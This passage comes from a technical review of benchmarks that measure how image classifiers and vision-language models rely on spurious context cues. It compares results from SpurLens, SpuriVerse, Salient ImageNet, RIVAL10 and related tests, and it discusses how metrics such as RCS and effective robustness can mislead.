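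Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Telling models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised LLaVA's hallucination rate with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking LLaVA to describe the image before answering lowered the rate to 5.6%, but also reduced the share of objects it recognised without the cue from 85.2% to 72.0%. The prompts seem mainly to have changed how readily the models answered "yes". Even naming the strongest cue in the prompt did not remove the gap.

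Hosseini and colleagues looked for the source by training simple classifiers on the features of a vision encoder, the part of a multimodal model that processes the image. The classifiers' average gap was about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's. The encoder's features therefore contain the cues, but the encoder may not favour them over the object, because a classifier trained on photographs of skis in snow can itself learn to rely on the snow.

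### SpuriVerse: starting from a model's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors rather than from objects or suggested cues. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors. They then prompted GPT-4o to flag the errors that came from spurious cues and describe those cues. It flagged 1,717 errors, and human reviewers kept 194 of these, correcting the descriptions where necessary.

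In one example, a model is asked about the weather in a sunny scene where someone is holding an umbrella, and it answers that it is raining. The umbrella is the spurious cue. To test whether the umbrella caused the error, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the umbrella and one without. An image generator then produced ten pictures of each. They kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it.

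This left 124 questions. For each question, the SpuriVerse benchmark contains the original image and the ten generated images with the cue, for a total of 1,364 items.

The final check is useful but lenient. With ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point difference amounts to three pictures. If a model's accuracy were 50% regardless of the cue, a question would pass by chance about 13% of the time with that model, and about 35% of the time with at least one of three such independent models. Since 64% of the questions passed, many of the cues must have a real effect, though some questions probably passed by chance.

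In SpuriVerse, each cue is one that people have named for a particular question. The cue may be an object, an action in the middle of the picture, or a resemblance, such as a mannequin that looks like a person. Only a third of the 124 cases involve objects that commonly appear together. SpuriVerse therefore covers mistakes that an object detector would miss, but some of them are closer to ordinary confusion than to reliance on a spurious feature in Singla and Feizi's sense. A single question can't show how often the cue misleads a model in general.

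### How the models scored

All 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on SpuriVerse's original images. The best, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 37.9%, and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. On randomly chosen questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored 64.0 to 85.5%.

The way the images were selected partly explains these low scores. GPT-4o had already got every original image wrong, so its 15.3% score mostly reflects variation between attempts. An image with an attractive wrong answer is also likely to mislead similar models. Scores below chance therefore do not mean that the models are generally worse than guessing when a spurious cue is present.

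The generated images are a somewhat fairer test because Yang and colleagues didn't select them one by one for GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o scored 47.0% on them, and two OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, scored 51.5% and 50.0%. Comparing these scores with those on random benchmark questions is still imprecise, because those are different questions with real photographs. The pictures without the cue would be a better baseline, particularly for models that weren't used in the selection.

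Prompting worked better on SpuriVerse than in SpurLens. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect on two of the three models tested. Telling the models to identify possible spurious features and not rely on them raised accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama-3.2-11B, and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2 percentage points. This instruction may help more on SpuriVerse because the most obvious answer is usually wrong.

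### Training models to resist the cues

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on most of the cues and tested them on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original images with unseen cues and on ordinary questions:

| Training images | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original images with cues | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
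| Generated images with cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learn a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. But the models could instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because it was wrong in nearly all the training images with cues. This would work on unseen cues but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and the models did lose 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Giving the fine-tuned models the generated pictures without the cue would test this explanation directly. The held-out group also has only about 25 original images, so each one changes the score by about 4 points.

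The method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), called PURGE, includes training images that count against such a shortcut. One version uses a language model and an object detector, much as SpurLens does, to sort images by whether they contain the object and the cue. A model learns to keep answering "yes" when the object appears without the cue, and to stop answering "yes" when the cue appears without the object. The loss combines the two aims:

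L = L_retain + λ · L_forget

L_retain rewards correct answers on the first group, L_forget penalises "yes" on the second, and λ sets their relative weight. Always answering "no" would lower L_forget but raise L_retain.

PURGE reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and in most tests it maintained or improved general performance. The vision encoder stayed fixed during training. If its features had contained only the spurious cues, changing the rest of the model could not have helped much. Some of the errors that Hosseini and colleagues trace to the encoder may therefore come from how the language model uses the encoder's features.

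General improvements do not reliably have the same effect. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) changed the context around objects and found that nearly all the models tested were vulnerable. Qwen2.5-VL was sometimes markedly more vulnerable than the older LLaVA-NeXT, despite better results on some general benchmarks. The paper attributes this to Qwen2.5-VL's larger training set, but the two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

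## Where the model rankings agree and where they conflict

No single ranking covers all the models. The noise tests include only a few image-text models, and the tests designed for image-text models mostly leave out ImageNet classifiers. An overall comparison therefore has to combine tests that differ in what they label, how they alter the image and how the model gives its answer. In the last column of the table, "own output" means the class scores a model learned to produce in training, and "new layer" means a linear layer that researchers trained on the model's frozen features.

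| Test | Labels and their source | Change to the image | Main score | Models | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet | Neural features for 232 classes; crowd workers | Noise on the features' regions | Core and spurious accuracy | 4 convolutional networks | Own output |
| RIVAL10 | Objects and attributes; crowd workers | Noise or grey on object or background | Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) | 17, including CLIP | New layer for all |
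| Salient ImageNet-1M | Neural features for 1,000 classes; crowd workers | Noise inside or outside the core region | Relative core sensitivity (RCS) | 42, including CLIP | Own output; new layer if self-supervised; CLIP zero-shot |
| Hard ImageNet | Objects in 15 classes; crowd workers | Object removed; noise | Accuracy without the object, RFS | 6 ImageNet networks | Own output; also a new layer for two |
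| Hard-Spurious-ImageNet | Boxes around objects; crowd workers | Object pasted onto its own or another background | Accuracy by background, size and position | 5 ImageNet networks and a few variants | Own output; CLIP fine-tuned |
| Spuriosity rankings | 630 spurious neural features; crowd workers | None | Spurious gap | 89, including CLIP | Own output; CLIP zero-shot and with a new layer |
| Spurious ImageNet | 100 combinations of neural features; two people | None; the object is absent | Mean AUC (mAUC) | 77 classifiers | Own output; CLIP fine-tuned |
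| COVAR | Image regions; clustering and an outlining program | Object placed in new scenes | Accuracy, background share of errors | 18 CLIP-type models | Zero-shot |
| SpurLens | Named objects; GPT-4 and a detector | None | Perception and hallucination gaps | 5 multimodal models | Yes or no, without training |
| SpuriVerse | Cues for 124 questions; GPT-4o and reviewers | Original and generated images | Accuracy | 15 multimodal models | Multiple choice, without training |

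### Three questions about the context

These tests measure three different things. Noise tests show whether a model does worse when the context is disturbed but the object is left intact. Spuriosity rankings show whether it does worse when the usual context is absent. Removing the object, or finding a photograph of a bird feeder without a bird, shows whether the context alone is enough to produce the prediction. Pasting an object onto another background combines several effects, because it removes the usual context and adds a new one that may suggest a different class.

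An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. The highest score among the other classes is always 3, so the model predicts "otter" whenever its otter score is above 3. An otter in full view adds 5 to the otter score, a half-hidden otter adds 2, and water adds 4. Noise on the water reduces the water's contribution from 4 to 3. Three in ten otters are half hidden.

| Photograph | Score, full view | Score, half hidden | Share classified as "otter" |
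|---|---|---|---|
| Otter in water | 9 | 6 | 100% |
| Otter in noisy water | 8 | 5 | 100% |
| Otter on land | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| Water, no otter | 4 | – | 100% |

Adding noise to the water does not lower this model's accuracy, so by that test it seems not to depend on water at all. Its spurious gap is 30 percentage points, which indicates moderate dependence. Yet it classifies every photograph of bare water as an otter. If water added 2.5 instead of 4, the accuracies in the first three rows would stay the same, but the model would no longer classify bare water as an otter.

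The choice of metric also matters. Suppose four in five ordinary otter photographs show water. The model then scores only the half-hidden otters on land, 6% of the total, below bare water. Its AUC would be high, at 0.94, even though it misclassifies every photograph of bare water.

The results for the small DeiT also conflict. When Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core region, it lost only 1.6 points of accuracy. But when Moayeri and colleagues removed the objects from the Hard ImageNet photographs, it still named the missing object's class more than half the time. One reason for the difference is that a background such as snow is still recognisable under the noise. DeiT also lost only 6.0 points when the noise covered the object, so a small loss under noise does not show that the model hardly needs the region covered.

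The two results also come from different classes, because the noise test leaves out the 15 Hard ImageNet classes. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because ConViT, a transformer with similar noise tolerance, still predicted the missing object 17 to 25% of the time in RIVAL10's more typical classes.

Few studies test the same models on more than one of these questions. *SpurLens* does, and its ranking of five multimodal models changes with the question. On COCO photographs that contain the target object, GPT-4o-mini is the most affected by the absence of its strongest cue, with a perception gap of 20.4 points. On photographs without the target, its hallucination gap is 9.8 points, the second smallest. LLaVA has the largest hallucination gap, 19.1 points, but a smaller perception gap of 16.0. The rankings differ partly because GPT-4o-mini answers "yes" less readily than the others,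 which leads it to miss more objects and hallucinate fewer.

### Five comparisons

The next table gives the results of the four tests that cover the widest range of models. "More" means that the first group named seems to depend more on context than the second, based on each study's own score.

| Comparison | RIVAL10 | Salient ImageNet-1M | Spuriosity rankings | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
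| Image-text or supervised | More | More (zero-shot) | Less (zero-shot); smaller advantage with a new layer | Less than the same designs trained on ImageNet alone (fine-tuned) |
| Self-supervised or supervised | More (SimCLR) | More in ResNets, less in transformers | Little difference | Less in one family |
| Transformer or convolutional | Sometimes more with weak noise, less with strong noise | More | Little difference | No clear difference |
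| Adversarial or standard training | More | More with an attack budget of 3, not with 1 | More | More |
| Larger pretraining data or ImageNet alone | Less (ViT compared with DeiT) | Less (ViT compared with DeiT) | Little difference apart from CLIP | Less in most cases |

All four columns show the same result only for adversarial training, though the two noise tests give conflicting results about the attack budget.

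### Why CLIP ranks both high and low

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten validation images per class with the strongest spurious cues and the ten with the weakest. Accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the images with weak cues. More accurate models did better on both sets, so the researchers fitted a line β that predicts one accuracy from the other, and measured how far each model lies above or below it:

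effective robustness = accuracy with weak cues − β(accuracy with strong cues)

If the line predicts 70% for a model and the model reaches 75%, its effective robustness is 5 points. Zero-shot CLIP models had the highest effective robustness and adversarially trained ResNets the lowest. The paper's introduction seems to state the reverse, but its results section and appendix both give this order.

Zero-shot CLIP therefore does best in this test and worst in relative core sensitivity. Fine-tuned CLIP models also do well on the cue-only photographs in Spurious ImageNet. However, the evidence suggests that training on ImageNet makes CLIP less robust, rather than fixing a weakness of the zero-shot model. When Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet layer on CLIP's frozen features, effective robustness fell considerably. Learning from ImageNet's labels seems to give CLIP some of ImageNet's associations.

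A more likely reason for CLIP's poor results under noise than zero-shot use is that noise in the scenery may disrupt CLIP's predictions, even if CLIP doesn't need any particular scenery to recognise an object. Zero-shot use can't be the main reason, because CLIP's sensitivity to the object was still relatively low on RIVAL10, where Moayeri and colleagues gave every model a trained layer. In Salient ImageNet-1M, CLIP's many errors on clean images lower the ratio further.

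The two rankings also cover different CLIP models. The CLIP transformers in the noise ranking are base-sized and classify 73 to 77% of the clean test images correctly. The fine-tuned CLIP model that scored best on the cue-only photographs is a larger transformer with 88.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues also found that three fine-tuned CLIP ConvNeXts scored slightly lower on those photographs than VOLO-D5, which was trained on ImageNet alone.

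Fine-tuned CLIP can still be sensitive to backgrounds. When Fatima and colleagues moved large, central objects from their own background to a random one, a fine-tuned CLIP transformer lost 24.9 points, while two supervised ResNet-50s lost 19.3 and 27.8 points.

Some of CLIP's lead on unaltered photographs could come from disagreement with ImageNet's labels rather than better recognition of objects in unusual places. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for another class. For example, a photograph of a car wheel with a strong spurious cue usually shows most of a car. If CLIP answers with a type of car, the answer is marked wrong and its accuracy on high-spuriosity images falls. The line then predicts lower accuracy on low-spuriosity images, which raises CLIP's effective robustness.

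The rankings also cover only cues learned from ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models have class-by-class gaps that correlate less with other models' gaps than those of any other group, so CLIP probably relies on partly different cues. On CounterAnimal, whose backgrounds were chosen for their effect on a CLIP model, CLIP ranks behind ImageNet networks. The claim that CLIP depends less on context is well supported for ImageNet's cues, but not for context in general.

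### The attack budget

The two noise tests seem to give conflicting results on the effect of adversarial training. Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 1 to 3 hardly changed RFS on RIVAL10 but clearly lowered RCS on Salient ImageNet-1M.

The difference comes mainly from errors on clean images, which are much more common with the larger budget in the 1,000-class task. The losses that noise causes are divided in almost the same way:

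| ResNet-50 | Loss from background noise (points) | Loss from noise on the object (points) | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8 | 34.6 | 4.5 |
| Budget of 1 | 7.1 | 35.5 | 5.0 |
| Budget of 3 | 5.1 | 25.7 | 5.1 |

For ResNet-18, the ratios are 4.3 and 4.1 with budgets of 1 and 3. By this measure, the budget makes little difference on Salient ImageNet-1M, as on RIVAL10. However, RFS fell as the budget rose in a later experiment with five budgets, so the budget may still have some effect.

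The table also shows a robust network losing less to background noise than the standard one. But the robust ResNet-50 that supplied Salient ImageNet's labels, which had a budget of 3, scores only 0.651 on the cue-only photographs, compared with 0.851 for a standard ResNet-50. Lower general accuracy explains part of this gap, since the robust network gets 57.9% of ImageNet right and the standard one 81.2%. However, the adversarially trained group also comes last on unaltered photographs after the adjustment for accuracy, and most of these networks lose more than standard ones on swapped backgrounds. The case against adversarial training is strong because this evidence doesn't depend on noise.

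### Architecture and self-supervision

The noise tests on Salient ImageNet-1M and RIVAL10 conflict less over transformers than their summaries suggest. Salient ImageNet-1M uses only weak noise, and with weak noise transformers sometimes scored below ResNets on RIVAL10 too.

None of the studies compared here isolates the effect of architecture. Results with pasted objects seem to support the view that transformers depend more on context. With large, central objects, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 22 to 27 percentage points for the two transformers and one hybrid network, and by 12 to 17 points for the two convolutional networks. However, Fatima and colleagues' results include two ResNet-50s, trained with different recipes, that had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images (80.2% and 80.3%) but lost 16.5 and 27.8 points. Changing the training recipe can therefore affect the drop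 about as much as changing the architecture.

How self-supervised models rank depends largely on the method and the baseline. SimCLR does poorly in both noise tests. It loses 12.1 points to background noise on Salient ImageNet-1M, compared with 7.8 for the supervised ResNet-50, so its low rank is not just an effect of the ratio. DINO's ResNet-50 loses only 6.2 points. Its RCS is 0.34, compared with 0.46 for the supervised network, but the two scores are nearly equal (0.62 and 0.63) when only the errors caused by noise are counted.

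Self-supervised models are too broad a category to rank. The only relevant pair of model families in Spurious ImageNet is ConvNeXt V2 and the original ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt V2, which learns to fill in missing parts of images before it sees labels, scores about 0.85 in its base and large versions, while the original scores about 0.80. But the second version also has a changed design, and the original base model was used to help select the misleading photographs, so a supervised ConvNeXt V2 would be a better comparison. In a different test, which removed image patches one at a time, a transformer trained to fill in missing parts relied slightly more on an object's surroundings than a supervised one did.

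### Larger pretraining data

More data can mean more classes, more captions or simply more images, and these have different effects. Spurious ImageNet is well suited to showing the benefit of added classes such as "bird feeder", but a noise test is not, because a network can learn to recognise feeders and still make mistakes when one is covered in noise.

Extra images without human labels can help too, but less predictably. Neuhaus and colleagues tested EfficientNets that had also trained on 300 million additional images labelled by another network. The extra images raised B7's score from 0.834 to 0.907 and B6's from 0.830 to 0.875. The smaller B5 scored highest at 0.924, ahead of the much larger L2 at 0.914. For a ResNeXt-50, 100 million extra images raised the score from 0.783 to 0.821, and a billion raised it to 0.857.

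In the noise tests, the evidence that more pretraining data helps comes mainly from comparing ViT with DeiT. This evidence is weak because the two models also differ in data augmentation. For now, the benefit is best supported for cues that have their own class labels in the additional data.

### Reading or running a comparison

The choice of test should depend on how the model will be used. A wildlife camera takes many pictures with no animal in them, so its operator needs to know whether the model will label a picture of water alone "otter". Someone who uses a classifier in a new region needs to know how well it recognizes otters in unfamiliar surroundings. Noise tests are most directly relevant when the camera produces noisy images. For a broader judgement, all three tests should cover the same models and classes.

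A ratio should appear beside the accuracies used to calculate it, because the ratio alone can hide a change in the number of errors. When Agarwal and colleagues changed the viewpoint in COVAR, the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B fell from 62.2% to 30.3%. The background's share of its errors hardly changed, from 15.7% to 17.1%, and they describe background errors as stable. But total errors almost doubled, so background errors rose from about 5.9% to 11.9% of all images.

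Comparing models by RCS requires similar clean accuracy, but that may not be enough. On Salient ImageNet-1M, ResNet-50 and the tiny Swin transformer both classify 92.2% of clean images correctly. ResNet-50 has the higher RCS, at 0.46 compared with 0.23 for Swin. But Swin ranks higher by the ratio of accuracy losses, because noise on the object lowers its accuracy 7.9 times as much as background noise does, compared with 4.5 times for ResNet-50. Swin loses so little accuracy under either kind of noise that its RCS mostly reflects errors it also makes on clean images.

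One solution is to raise the noise for the more tolerant model until the two models' average accuracies under noise match as well. RFS and RCS then have the same denominator for both models, and the original errors count equally. Testing each model at several noise levels would show whether the ranking depends on the level. For CLIP, Wang and colleagues report both a zero-shot result and one with a trained layer, which also helps because the two can differ considerably.

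The test images should be new to every model. Hard ImageNet and the spuriosity rankings use ImageNet's validation images, which are a better choice than the training images in Salient ImageNet-1M's test set. Web collections may contain even the validation images, so recently taken photographs are safer for testing models trained on those collections. Researchers should avoid selecting images because a model they intend to rank gets them wrong. If they need a model to find candidate images, they can leave that model and its close relatives out of the comparison.

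Results for individual classes are often more useful than an average across classes, which can hide negative spurious gaps. Wang and colleagues found such gaps in 15.7% of the classes. For "car wheel", models were on average 54.2 points less accurate when the spurious cues were strong.

Models are fairly similar in which features affect their accuracy. When Wang and colleagues greyed out, blurred or scrambled the regions of all 5,000 labelled features, the resulting accuracy changes for a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT had a correlation of 0.72. The main exception was scrambling, which often lowered the ResNet's accuracy but hardly affected the DeiT's.

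A class-level comparison should use the same cue for every model. *SpurLens* reports each model's own strongest cue, so its figures for "American alligator" include a gap of 4.0 points for turtles in Qwen2-VL and 24.7 points for lily pads in Llama-3.2. These figures don't show which model depends more on lily pads.

Class-level results also need more photographs per class than ImageNet's validation set has. With ten images at each end of a ranking and an accuracy of about 80%, the accuracy gap for one class has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 130 new photographs with the cue and 130 without it.
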